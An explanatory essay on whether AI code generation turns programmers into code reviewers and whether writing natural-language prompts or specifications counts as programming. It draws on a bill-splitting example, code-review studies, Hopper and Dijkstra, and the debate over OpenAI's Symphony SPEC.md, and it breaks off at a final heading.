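# Whether AI code generation makes programmers into reviewers, and whether specifying in natural language is programming

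## What programs, specifications and code reviews are

Computer programming is the work of giving a computer instructions that it can carry out. For most of the field's history this meant writing source code, which is text in a formal language such as Python, Java or Go, whose rules define what each line means. People can now also describe what they want in ordinary language, in an instruction called a prompt, and have an AI model write the source code. In many organisations AI models write much of it. This change has led to claims that writing prompts is programming and that programmers are becoming reviewers of code written by machines. Both claims use terms that had fairly settled meanings before AI models wrote any code.

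### From a wish to a running program

Suppose some friends want an app that splits a restaurant bill evenly among n people. Before anyone can build it, somebody has to turn that wish into a specification, which is a statement of what the app must do. The specification might be that, given a total in cents and a number of people n, the app must return n whole-cent amounts that add up to the total and differ from each other by at most one cent. Many different programs could satisfy it.

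In the Computer Things newsletter *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, defined a specification as a collection of statements that people use to determine whether a system is correct. The statements can be in mathematical notation or plain prose. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, compared specifications to an architect's blueprints in the Communications of the ACM essay *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (2015). He estimated that a couple of prose sentences would adequately specify 95% of the code that programmers write. The bill splitter seems to belong to that 95%.

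Source code that meets the request could look like this, in Go:

```go
func split(total, n int) []int {
    shares := make([]int, n)
    for i := range shares {
        shares[i] = total / n
        if i < total%n {
            shares[i]++
        }
    }
    return shares
}
```

The function divides the total by the number of people and rounds each share down to a whole cent. It then adds one cent to each share, starting with the first person on the list, until no leftover cents remain. For $100.00 and three people, it returns 3334, 3333 and 3333 cents.

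A processor cannot run this source code directly. A program called a compiler first follows the rules of the programming language to translate it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor executes. The friends install the compiled program on their phones and never see the Go code.

A test is code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. One test might check that $90.00 split among three people comes to $30.00 each. The function passes, but so would a worse program that rounds every share down and discards the leftover cents. In Computer Things, Wayne describes a function that should find the largest number in a list, and a test that checks that the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3. A function that returns the greatest distance from zero would also pass, though for −5 and 1 it would return 5. Wayne therefore counts a test as a specification,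 but an insufficient one.

The $90.00 test also misses a defect in the Go function. If the restaurant refunds the $100.00, the total becomes −10,000 cents. Go's division then leaves a remainder of −1, so the condition on the fifth line never holds, and the three friends get back $99.99 between them. The amounts don't add up to the total, so the program breaks its specification.

### The odd cent

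When three friends split $100.00, one of them pays $33.34, and the specification doesn't determine which one. If dividing the total by n leaves a remainder of r cents, then r people pay an extra cent, and there are n!/(r!(n−r)!) ways to pick them, all of which satisfy the specification. There are three ways for this bill and 252 for a bill of $100.05 among ten people. The Go function charges the extra cent to whoever comes first on the list because its author, human or machine, happened to write the condition that way. This is an example of underspecification, where the instructions leave open a choice that affects what the program does.

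Companies that handle shared money have settled the matter in different ways. On the help page of the bill-splitting app Tricount, users learn that one of three people sharing $100 will have a share of $33.34, and no more than that. Its competitor Splitwise once handed out the extra pennies at random, as its staff explained in Splitwise's undated reply to *[BUG] splitting expense by shares calculation isn't accurate*; a user had found that deleting a digit and typing it again changed the amount owed. The e-commerce company Shopify offers programmers three rules in its *money* library. Leftover cents can go to the shares from left to right, from right to left, or to whichever shares lie nearest to the next whole cent. (The last rule is no help with an even split, where all the shares are equally near.)

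Lamport held that nobody should need to read code to find out what it does. The bill specification fails by that standard, since a friend who wonders why she always pays the extra cent would have to look at the Go code. Adding that the extra cents go to people in alphabetical order would fix this, unless two people at the table have the same name. Computer scientists call adding such a requirement refinement, because it makes the specification stricter, so that fewer programs satisfy it. Formal notation doesn't automatically prevent such gaps either. Wayne wrote the largest-number specification in logic, then admitted in a footnote that it leaves open what happens when the set is empty.

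People often confuse underspecification with run-to-run variation, in which the same model returns different output for the same input because of how models pick words and how companies run them. Either can occur without the other. If a model receives the bill specification a hundred times and returns the identical Go function each time, there is no variation, but the person who wrote the prompt still hasn't chosen who pays the odd cent. If the prompt includes the alphabetical rule, the model could return a hundred differently written functions that all charge the same people the same amounts. When both occur, the same prompt may produce an app that charges Anna the odd cent on Monday and, after someone regenerates it, one that charges Ben on Tuesday.

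Splitwise's random pennies were a matter of neither kind. There the finished program drew lots, and a complete specification could have required exactly that.

### Pull requests and reviews

Programmers on a team seldom add new code directly to the shared program. Instead, they open a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. Code review means reading and judging those changes before accepting them into the shared program.

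*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how code review worked at Google before AI models wrote code there. A programmer who had made a change first looked over the differences between the old and new code and the results of automatic checks, then sent the change to one or more reviewers, who attached comments to particular lines. The programmer answered or revised, and a reviewer finally marked the change "Looks Good To Me". In records of about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, the median change was 24 lines long and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Most changes had one reviewer, who left no comment beyond the approval. Quick approval of small changes therefore predates AI coding, and a reviewer's silence does not by itself show that review has declined.

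Shopify's third rule for the odd cent went through a similar review in the public pull request *Create new :nearest strategy for Money::Allocator*. Merchants had complained of overcharges of a cent or two that were really due to rounding. A programmer proposed giving the leftover cent to the share nearest the next whole cent, but kept the old rule as the default so that applications would change only if their developers opted in. A reviewer noticed that some of the arithmetic had changed and asked whether this would break anything that had worked before. The programmer ran the relevant new tests against the old code, and they passed. Someone pointed out that the library's documentation did not mention the rules. Participants also discussed why the right-to-left rule existed, since anyone could reverse the list instead. The programmer agreed that the rule was redundant but kept it because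 Shopify's core system occasionally used it.

### What reviewers are looking for

Only part of that conversation concerned possible bugs, which is typical of code reviews. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Before the survey, they had sorted 570 comments from actual reviews and found that 14% concerned defects. These were mostly small logic errors, such as overlooking a case like the refund in the bill splitter, and only six comments dealt with high-level defects.

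A larger share of the comments, 29%, was about maintaining standards through better coding practices, removing unused code and making code easier to read. This was Google's original motive for code review. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it to force developers to write code that other developers could understand.

Review also spreads knowledge. The reviewer learns how a part of the system works, and the author learns the team's habits. This is presumably why Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. The last purpose of review is to keep the team aware of changes. One developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed added a group mailing list as an optional reviewer so that the whole team would hear about a change before it was added to the code. Managers liked that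 nobody could alter the code in secret.

A machine might serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An automatic checker that catches the refund defect does not teach a second person on the team how the bill splitter works. That knowledge also affects how well people review. Programmers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Of these programmers, 91% said they take longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which the programmers described as deeper and more detailed.

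### The two claims

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a task is done. From a single prompt, an agent could write the bill splitter, test it, correct it and open the pull request. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, and found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

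The best-known version of the first claim comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said in a talk that language models are a new kind of computer and that people program them in English. Conffab posted the talk as *Andrej Karpathy: Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025). In the version in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, the model is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions directly, and the text given to the model is the program.

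The strongest argument that specifying in natural language is programming comes from history. Programmers moved from machine code to languages such as Fortran and gave up control of details that a compiler could handle. Someone who writes the Go function doesn't choose which part of the processor holds Anna's share. Someone who writes a prompt gives up more control, but still decides what the program should do, checks what it does, and revises the prompt until the two match. On this view, the remaining difference is that the result is less deterministic. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, notes in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* (2025) that a Fortran function compiled a hundred times has the same bugs every time, while a stored prompt isn't guaranteed to give the same result.

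Academic support for the claim covers more than one use of prompts. Guy, de Halleux and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts are Programs*, argued that a prompt has much in common with a traditional program. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, wrote about prompts that developers build into software features, which a model runs again each time someone uses the feature. The bill splitter's Go function no longer needs its prompt once the agent has finished, and the friends could delete the prompt without affecting the function. An argument about prompts that keep running therefore does not automatically apply to the bill splitter's prompt.

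"Less deterministic" also describes variation between runs, but the handling of the odd cent would remain unspecified even if the model gave the same output every time. The computer scientist Tony Hoare explained the difference another way in a remark to Advait Sarkar, which appears in a 2022 paper republished by HackerNoon. He said that a compiler maps a program to a finite set of valid programs in the target language, whereas infinitely many programs might satisfy a specification. If Hoare is right, the first claim depends on how many of the important choices the prompt's author has made.

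The second claim is about people's jobs. Patrick Debois wrote in *Four Patterns of AI Native Dev* that developers are shifting from producing code to reviewing it and making decisions. An engineer whom Anthropic (2025) interviewed estimated that the job had moved "70%+ to being a code reviewer/reviser". Programmers have always reviewed code, and at Google in 2016 they spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on it. The strong form of the claim is that programmers now spend the time they used to spend writing code on reading and judging it, because agents produce code faster than people do and somebody has to take responsibility for it.

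One engineer's estimate cannot establish that AI code generation makes programmers into reviewers. Researchers at Anthropic surveyed 132 colleagues and interviewed 53 of them, but could not tell whether people spent the time they saved on more engineering, on checking the model's output or on something else. The claim can be tested by splitting it into five questions: who writes the code, who specifies it, who checks it, how much of it anyone reads, and how people divide their time.

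The answers can differ for specifying, checking and reading. Anthropic's 2026 analysis attributed about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) to people, but only 20% of execution decisions (how to do it). The odd cent shows that the two are hard to separate, since a choice about who pays can look like a detail of the code. The publisher O'Reilly described a team in which five to ten agents check each change in parallel, while the human reviewer skims most pull requests for design violations and obvious problems and assumes that the code works. The records would show a human approval in each case, regardless of how much the person had read.

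Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was asked what human engineers were for if Claude Code wrote its own code. According to The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic's Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role*, he replied that someone has to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, but he did not list reviewing. The software developer Matteo Vaccari argues, in an article summarised in *Recent Changes* (Fowler, 2026), that when AI writes the code, developers become its customers, and the tests a customer would care about become the main contract between them and the machine.

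## Earlier attempts to program in English, and Dijkstra's objection

In December 1953, Grace Hopper, a mathematician and US Navy reservist who had worked on some of the first American computers, proposed to her managers at Remington Rand that computers be programmed in English. They told her that it couldn't work because computers didn't understand English words. In her *Keynote Address* (1978) to a conference on the history of programming languages, she recalled answering that she had never expected a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits.

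### Automatic programming

Most programmers at the time wrote machine code, and they used "automatic programming" for almost anything that spared them part of this work. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, used it for what programmers now call an assembler. A person wrote a short code such as CLA, and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. Hopper's first compiler, written in 1951 and 1952, copied ready-made routines from a library and adjusted the addresses in them. People had done both jobs badly by hand. Hopper called programmers lousy adders and lousy copyists who turned Bs into 13s. Fortran came next and let scientists write formulas. Hopper's employer, by then called Sperry Rand, advertised her English-like language in a brochure titled *Introducing a New Language for Automatic Programming Univac Flow-Matic* (1957).

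According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automatic programming*, the term originally meant that a computer translated an algorithm, or step-by-step method, into machine code. By the 1970s it also meant that the computer worked out the algorithm from a compact description of the problem, within some fixed class of problems.

The software researcher David Parnas wrote in 1985 that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one programmers then had. Brooks quoted the remark with approval in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). The remark seems to support the historical argument that prompting is programming, since assemblers and Fortran once counted as automatic programming too. But Parnas also argued, in Brooks's summary, that people usually have to specify the method of solution and not just the problem. Someone who asks an AI model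 for a bill splitter states only the problem, while a Fortran programmer still had to write the method.

Betty Holberton's Sort-Merge Generator, which convinced Hopper that a computer could write programs, was an early exception. It took a description of some files and produced a complete program to sort and merge them. Brooks explained that this worked for sorting because a few parameters describe the problem, programmers know many methods for solving it, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine extending the technique to ordinary software. Language models have now done this, so a prompt is a bigger departure from Fortran than Parnas's remark suggests.

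### What FLOW-MATIC and COBOL took from English

Hopper wanted a language for people in business, who in her experience were better with words than with symbols. Mathematicians already shared a notation, so "SIN" meant sine in Berlin and Tokyo, but data processing had nothing similar. Her group went through more than 500 data-processing programs, wrote down what people were doing in them, and arrived at about 30 verbs, which went into FLOW-MATIC. In the manual, *UNIVAC FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958), Sperry Rand promised that accountants and managers could use the language with little training, because the computer would accept descriptions in "the businessman's vocabulary".

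The manual's main example concerns a manufacturer with two magnetic tapes, one listing its stock and the other its prices. The program adds a price to each item in stock and makes a separate list of items without a price. When the product numbers on the two tapes match, the program runs `TRANSFER A TO C` and then `MOVE UNIT-PRICE (B) TO UNIT-PRICE (C)`. An English speaker could swap the two verbs without changing the meaning, but in FLOW-MATIC, TRANSFER copies a whole item into another of the same size, while MOVE copies individual fields, such as the price.

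Some of the other rules had little to do with English. A word could have at most 12 characters and a statement at most 60 words, counting punctuation marks. Every statement was a command, because Hopper's group also wanted to be able to use German words, and by her account a command was the only German sentence that began with a verb. The compiler recognised verbs by their first and third letters, since the first two wouldn't have distinguished DISPLAY from DIVIDE. Programmers described the data by filling in printed forms with the position and length of each field, rather than by writing sentences.

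When Hopper's group asked for a larger budget, it offered to run a small English program for the managers, then the same program with French words, and then with German ones. The managers were horrified, and the group spent four months assuring them that it would program only in English. Hopper thought FLOW-MATIC "was never anything but a code", because one could replace all the words and still have the same program.

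Being a code had advantages. A TEST statement, which compares a field with a fixed value, had to end with a phrase beginning with OTHERWISE, so the programmer always had to decide what would happen in the remaining cases. English has no such rule, so "If the bill divides evenly, everyone pays the same" is an acceptable sentence even though it leaves out what to do with the odd cent when the bill doesn't divide evenly.

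Sperry Rand admitted that FLOW-MATIC couldn't protect people from mistakes in logic. The statements in the stock program, for example, read just as well whether or not the tapes are sorted, but the program works only if both tapes are in order of product number. If the price tape is out of order, the program can skip a price that it needs later and list the item as unpriced.

FLOW-MATIC was the major predecessor of COBOL, according to the abstract of the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980). A group of computer makers and users began work on COBOL in 1959, with the support of the US Department of Defense, and expected that beginners would write it and managers would read it. A COBOL programmer could start on the restaurant bill like this:

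```cobol
DIVIDE BILL BY PEOPLE GIVING SHARE REMAINDER LEFTOVER.
```

Most readers can guess roughly what this does, but they are less likely to guess that COBOL drops any digits that don't fit into SHARE. If SHARE has two decimal places, splitting a $100.00 bill among three people gives $33.33 each, and the remaining cent stays in LEFTOVER until the programmer writes another statement to move it. The COBOL standard, not English, gives the sentence its single meaning.

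Even the COBOL standard left room for disagreement. Hopper said that compiler writers had interpreted it differently, and the Navy, which owned at least one of every kind of computer, wanted the same program to give the same answers on all of them. The Navy called her back to duty in the late 1960s, and she supervised work on a set of programs that tested each compiler against the standard.

### Deciding what to say

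In 1952 Hopper said she could make a computer do anything she could completely define. Much of *No Silver Bullet* is about how hard it is to define things completely. Brooks divided the difficulties of making software into essential and accidental ones, terms he took from Aristotle. The essential difficulties lie in the software itself, because somebody has to specify, design and test a large set of concepts that fit together. The accidental ones come from expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting them to run on a real machine.

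If accidental work is a fraction a of the total effort, eliminating it makes the job 1/(1 − a) times as fast, so a tenfold gain would require a to be at least 0.9. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would put a below 0.5 and the possible gain below a factor of two. High-level languages had brought at least a fivefold gain, by most observers' reckoning, but they did so by removing accidental difficulties that programmers no longer faced. By this reasoning, programming in English would save little, because the hard part is "deciding what to say, not saying it".

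Brooks also thought that clients don't know what they want and can't completely specify a modern program until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes and revising the requirements. AI models make this much faster. The friends could have a bill splitter within minutes, use it at dinner, notice that Anna keeps paying the extra cent, and change the prompt.

Brooks's division applies less neatly to a machine that settles essential questions itself. On his terms, what to do with the odd cent is an essential question, yet a model can settle it and save the friends the work without them deciding anything.

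### Dijkstra's argument

Brooks expected better notation to bring small gains. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that giving up formal notation would make matters worse. He gave his reasons in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), a two-page essay published in the Springer volume *Program Construction* and also known as EWD667, its number in his series of manuscripts.

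The essay begins with an old complaint, that computers carry out even obviously mistaken instructions. Some people blamed the formal notation and proposed machines that would accept ordinary language. Such machines would be more complicated, but if they did more of the work, they would be easier to use.

Dijkstra's first reply was that this treats the work as a fixed amount to be shared out. Communicating across an interface also takes work, so changing the interface can add work for both people and machines. Someone who describes the bill splitter in English doesn't have to learn Go, but does have to find out how the machine interpreted the description, perhaps by trying different bills until an amount looks wrong, and then reword the description to prevent the error. Dijkstra appealed to "sobering experience" and gave no measurements, so he established here only that the total work could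 rise, not that it must.

Dijkstra's second point was that formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their own language, because a few simple rules determine which manipulations of a formal text are legitimate. He wrote that a native tongue feels natural because people can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". Suppose one of the friends asks that everyone pay the same whole number of cents and that the payments add up to the bill. This sounds fair, but for $100.00 and three people it requires a whole number x such that 3x = 10,000, and no such number exists.

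A compiler catches a different kind of nonsense. Go's compiler would reject a program that divided the total by a piece of text or an undefined variable, but it accepts the function that loses a cent on refunds. Dijkstra acknowledged that although high-level languages had turned many silly mistakes into error messages, the machine could still carry out nonsensical instructions.

Dijkstra drew his evidence from the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that algebra in the Muslim world died when it went back to words after trying some symbols. Mathematics then advanced in Western Europe, he said, thanks to the symbols of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole, and schoolchildren can now do what once took a genius. There is much truth in this. A teenager can solve x² + 10x = 39 by following a rule, whereas al-Khwarizmi,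 in the ninth century, explained the solution in sentences and drew squares to justify it.

Dijkstra's account of the history is too simple, though. Al-Khwarizmi's algebra was verbal from the beginning, and Omar Khayyam was still extending algebra to cubic equations more than two hundred years later. Mathematicians today write much of their work in prose, with symbols where they need them. The history is evidence that notation helps people calculate and check each other's reasoning, but not that they need it to state what they want calculated.

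Dijkstra also imagined that computers had accepted only people's native languages from the start. Computer science would then have consisted mainly of finding a way from ordinary language to a sufficiently well-defined formal system, which he guessed might have taken a few thousand years. He suspected that machines programmed in Dutch or Swahili would be as hard to build as to use.

### English as a programming language

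In January 2023 Andrej Karpathy posted on Twitter that "the hottest new programming language is English", a claim he expanded on in his 2025 talk. In February 2025, before the talk, he coined the term "vibe coding" in another post. He used it for working with an AI model in a way that let one "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the errors. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects, but said it wasn't really coding.

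People have since applied the term "vibe coding" to almost any programming with AI, but in Karpathy's original sense, someone who prompts an agent and then reads all the code isn't vibe coding. This matters for the claim that programmers are becoming reviewers, because a vibe coder neither writes the code nor reviews it, and judges the result by running the program.

Vibe coding instructions can be precise, even in English. One of Karpathy's examples was a request to halve the padding on a sidebar, which he made because he was too lazy to find the right place in the code.

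### Which premises still hold

In April 2025 a user called nimbleplum40 posted *Dijkstra On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (2025) to the forum Hacker News, where it drew 275 comments. One commenter thought that language models had made Dijkstra's argument less clear-cut. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez has since used his essay to criticise an OpenAI specification.

Dijkstra started from a machine that obediently follows its instructions, and language models don't fit that description. FLOW-MATIC's compiler needed the right verb in the right format, whereas a model can work from a misspelt, incomplete request and will usually fill the gaps with something sensible. It can also get from ordinary language to a formal system in seconds, rather than the few thousand years Dijkstra guessed. But models still depend on formal notation. They learned to write code from the enormous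 amount that people had already written, and they still produce the bill splitter in Go, with a compiler to reject some of the nonsense.

The remaining premise is that a writer may not notice when a sentence is ambiguous or leaves something out. A machine that fills gaps well can make this harder to notice. A FLOW-MATIC programmer who forgot the OTHERWISE phrase had broken a rule of the language, but the friend who forgets the odd cent gets an app that works. The more reasonable the model's choice, the less likely she is to find out that it made one.

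One objection is that people give each other loose instructions all the time and rely on the listener to interpret them, because most of what they leave open doesn't matter to them. That fairly describes three friends at dinner, but not the merchants who complained to Shopify about a cent or two. The prompt often doesn't show which kind of user a model is writing for.

The agent could close this particular gap by asking "Who should pay the extra cent?", and the friends could also tell it to list all the choices it had made for them. That list would be short for a bill splitter, but for a large program somebody would have to read pages of questions about rounding, refunds and people with the same name. Answering them all would be the kind of extra work at the interface that Dijkstra had in mind.

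## OpenAI's Symphony specification and whether a detailed specification is code

Some programmers prefer to settle such questions before asking an agent for code, by writing a specification or correcting one that an agent has drafted. This is usually called spec-driven development, and it has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in about 73,000 public GitHub projects, nearly all of them from 2025 or later.

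### Three kinds of spec-driven development

Birgitta Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, sorted the approaches by what happens to the specification after the code is written. In spec-first development, people write a specification for one task and don't necessarily keep it. In spec-anchored development, they keep it and update it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source development, they edit only the specification. Friends who worked this way would add the rule about alphabetical order to their document and have an agent write the Go function again. The practitioners' guide *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) uses the same three levels and treats code as an implementation detail of the specification.

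The claim that specifying is programming fits spec-as-source best, because the specification replaces source code as what people keep, edit and consult to find out what the program does. Böckeler tried this with Tessl's tool, which marked its code files "GENERATED FROM SPEC - DO NOT EDIT". When she generated code several times from one specification, the results differed, so she made the text more and more specific to get more repeatable code.

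Few projects seem to go that far. In the 266 active projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined closely, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded version. This is partly because OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, creates a new file for each change.

The makers of OpenSpec and GitHub's Spec Kit tell users to write down what the program should do and leave out how. But a language model that judged 1,000 of the users' documents for the study found implementation detail in 77.6% of them, usually the names of functions, files or data structures. Developers said in interviews that they added this detail when they didn't trust the agent with a hard task, or when the agent couldn't have known something, such as how their company's internal systems communicate.

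Specifications also need checking. When Böckeler used Amazon's tool Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that she would rather have reviewed code. The tool users whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had moved from writing code to specifying it, but they generally did not review either carefully. Most read their specifications only in part or had other agents check them. Nearly all relied on agent-written tests to check the code, and only some also read it.

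### What is in SPEC.md

OpenAI's Symphony, a program that hands out work to coding agents, is an unusually detailed example. A team lists its tasks in Linear, a project-management service. Symphony checks the list every 30 seconds by default, gives each open task its own folder and agent, and restarts the agent if it crashes or stalls.

Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) described Symphony as "technically just a SPEC.md file" in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, and encouraged readers to have a coding agent build their own version from it. OpenAI also published a version written in the programming language Elixir. According to Lossless Group's profile *Symphony*, OpenAI labelled that version a prototype for evaluation only and recommended that people build a sturdier one from the specification.

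Parts of SPEC.md are ordinary prose, such as the opening description of the problems that Symphony solves. Other parts list the fields of each record. A task, for example, has a title, a priority that is either a whole number or empty, and a list of lowercase labels. SPEC.md also contains formulas, including one for how many more agents Symphony may start. One summary of the settings is "intentionally redundant so a coding agent can implement the config layer quickly".

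SPEC.md also contains pseudocode, which looks like source code but doesn't follow the rules of any particular language. A later revision, OpenAI's *Symphony Service Specification*, includes this loop, which goes through the waiting tasks in order and stops when no more agents may start:

```
for issue in sort_for_dispatch(issues):
  if no_available_slots(state):
    break
```

The order of the tasks is Symphony's version of the odd cent. If there is room for one more agent and two tasks are waiting, the one with the higher priority goes first, then the older one, and if they still tie, the one whose identifier comes first alphabetically. (Alphabetically, ABC-10 comes before ABC-9.)

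OpenAI deliberately left some larger choices open. SPEC.md marks these as "implementation-defined", including whether an agent needs permission before it runs a command. One version of Symphony could approve every command automatically while another asked a person each time, and both would satisfy the specification as long as their makers documented the choice.

### Gonzalez's argument and the Haskell rebuild

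Gabriella Gonzalez thought that SPEC.md was really code. The blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on Haskell for all, expands on a comic strip in which a specification precise enough to generate a program turns out to be code. Gonzalez quoted its field lists, formulas and pseudocode, and argued that making a specification precise enough for an agent to build from reliably means turning it into code or something very like it. The post uses Dijkstra's point about interfaces to explain why this work can't disappear.

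If Gonzalez is right, people who expect to save time by writing a specification and delegating the coding are mistaken, because the specification isn't simpler than the program. By Gonzalez's measure, SPEC.md was already one sixth as long as the Elixir version. Adding everything still missing would make it resemble the map in a Borges story that is as large as the empire it depicts.

Gonzalez also disputed that writing a specification first guarantees careful thought. Specifying is supposed to be harder than coding, since people do it to examine a project critically before they start. A company that adopts specifications to deliver faster has a reason to skip that examination. Gonzalez judged parts of SPEC.md to be AI-written "slop", sentences that look like a specification but reflect no understanding of the whole.

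In March 2026 Gonzalez followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony from SPEC.md in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when Gonzalez pointed them out. Gonzalez then gave the program a sample task, to create a blank repository (an empty project folder with a change history). The agent that Symphony started kept running without making progress, and no error messages appeared.

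OpenAI had better results. Kotliarskyi and colleagues wrote in April that OpenAI's agent, Codex, had built the Elixir version in one attempt and then succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They didn't explain what counted as success, and they used these builds to find ambiguities in the specification. In *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built Symphony recalled extracting the specification from the Elixir program, having Codex implement it in different languages, and fixing the gaps that each attempt revealed. Much of the detail in SPEC.md therefore came from existing code, which fits Gonzalez's view that somebody has to do the programming at some point.

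The Haskell build is weaker evidence. It was one attempt with one agent, and agents have improved a great deal since. It also doesn't show whether the fault lay in SPEC.md or in how Claude followed it. Gonzalez's other example, the data format YAML, has the same problem. YAML has a very detailed specification and official tests, yet most YAML programs don't fully conform to the specification. Their programmers may have broken rules that were clear.

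### A specification as a set of programs

Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* responds to the same comic strip but doesn't mention Gonzalez. Wayne says a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is a single program in that set. If the set has more than one member, the specification and the code are different.

In Wayne's example, a businessperson asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. A phone app or a terminal command would satisfy this request. The businessperson then adds that the tool should be a text box on a website, which rules out both. But the website could still multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, and so convert 100 miles to 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometres, unless another sentence specified which number to use.

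Each addition refines the specification, which means that every program that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. Someone who kept refining until only one program satisfied the specification would have written code. Wayne argues that people can usually stop much earlier. He calls a specification sufficient once its author would be satisfied with any program written in good faith to meet it. The good-faith condition excludes, for example, a website that converts miles correctly but secretly mines cryptocurrency.

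If A is the set of programs that the author would accept and G is the set of programs written in good faith, a specification S is sufficient when every program in both P(S) and G is also in A. Sufficiency therefore depends on what the author would accept as well as on the text. A businessperson who doesn't care about the third digit can stop at "a text box on a website", but a surveyor has to specify more. Sufficiency also depends on the model, because a better model makes fewer unreasonable choices. The same short request may be sufficient this year when it wasn't last year.

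Wayne applies the test too generously when he says that the specification was sufficient if the businessperson is happy with whatever Claude makes. Their satisfaction shows only that one program was acceptable, and the definition requires all the reasonable ones to be. The friend who likes her bill splitter might have disliked the version that charges her the extra cent.

Some edits to a specification also change what it requires instead of refining it. In the April text of SPEC.md, a program "should" watch its settings file for changes, but in OpenAI's later revision it "MUST" detect them, which is stricter. Another edit changed what a program does when it finds an invalid time limit for a setup script. Under the April text, it falls back on the default of 60 seconds. Under the later revision, it has to reject the settings, so a program that followed the earlier sentence exactly violates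 the new one.

A commenter replying to Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* on the forum Lobsters gave a good example for Wayne's side. The commenter pointed out that the JavaScript specification is so detailed that researchers have tried to derive a working interpreter from it automatically, yet it doesn't cover garbage collection, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. Browser makers handle this in their own ways. The commenter considered the specification simpler than their code, and thought nobody could get anywhere near a commercial JavaScript engine from the specification alone.

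### Waiting longer after each failure

One rule in SPEC.md shows where the two arguments apply. When an agent fails, Symphony waits before it tries the task again. The wait in milliseconds is

`delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), 300000)`

where 300,000 is a default that users can change. The wait starts at ten seconds and doubles each time until it reaches five minutes. Someone might instead have written "wait longer after each failure", and a program that adds one second each time would satisfy that sentence.

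| Attempt | Without the limit | Symphony's wait | Adding one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 20 s | 20 s | 2 s |
| 3 | 40 s | 40 s | 3 s |
| 4 | 80 s | 80 s | 4 s |
| 5 | 160 s | 160 s | 5 s |
| 6 | 320 s | 300 s | 6 s |
| 7 | 640 s | 300 s | 7 s |

Symphony's first six waits total 610 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the other program. If a service that the agents need is down, the other program completes 34 waits in the time Symphony takes for six, and after each wait it starts another agent, which costs money.

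The last row shows that Symphony's seventh wait is no longer than its sixth, so the formula doesn't satisfy "wait longer after each failure". Taken literally, the English sentence rules out any fixed limit that the waits actually reach. Whoever wrote it probably meant that the waits should grow for a while and never shrink, but few readers would notice the difference without working through the numbers.

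Even the formula doesn't determine every wait. After an agent finishes normally, Symphony checks a second later whether the task needs more work, and it numbers this check attempt 1. If the next agent fails, the pseudocode calls an undefined function, `next_attempt_from`, to get the new attempt number. A program that adds one to the last number would wait 20 seconds before retrying, while one that counts only failures would wait 10.

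Gonzalez's argument holds for the parts of a program where the author would accept only one behaviour, or very few. Somebody had to choose the ten seconds, the doubling and the five-minute limit, and writing those choices in SPEC.md takes as much thought as writing them in Elixir, so it seems fair to call that programming. Wayne's argument applies when any reasonable program would do. A developer who wants failed tasks tried again, and doesn't mind how often, can write the vague sentence and leave the rest to the model, which will probably produce a sensible pattern of waits.

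A long specification usually contains both kinds of passage, so comparing its length with that of the code proves little. Another Lobsters commenter counted 3,388 lines of Markdown, the text format of SPEC.md, and 16,063 lines of Elixir in Symphony's repository, and took the gap as evidence against Gonzalez. But the retry formula is one line, and many lines of Elixir may involve no choice that anyone cares about. A third developer in the thread had an agent build a prototype from a detailed specification and, after tidying up the prototype, had less code than specification.

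Wayne's test concerns what the person who wrote the specification would accept, and OpenAI was content to let each version of Symphony have its own policy on permissions. But a company that runs one of these versions may care a great deal whether the agents ask before they run commands. If it does, SPEC.md isn't sufficient for that company, and someone there has to refine it or inspect the program.

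### A library with no code

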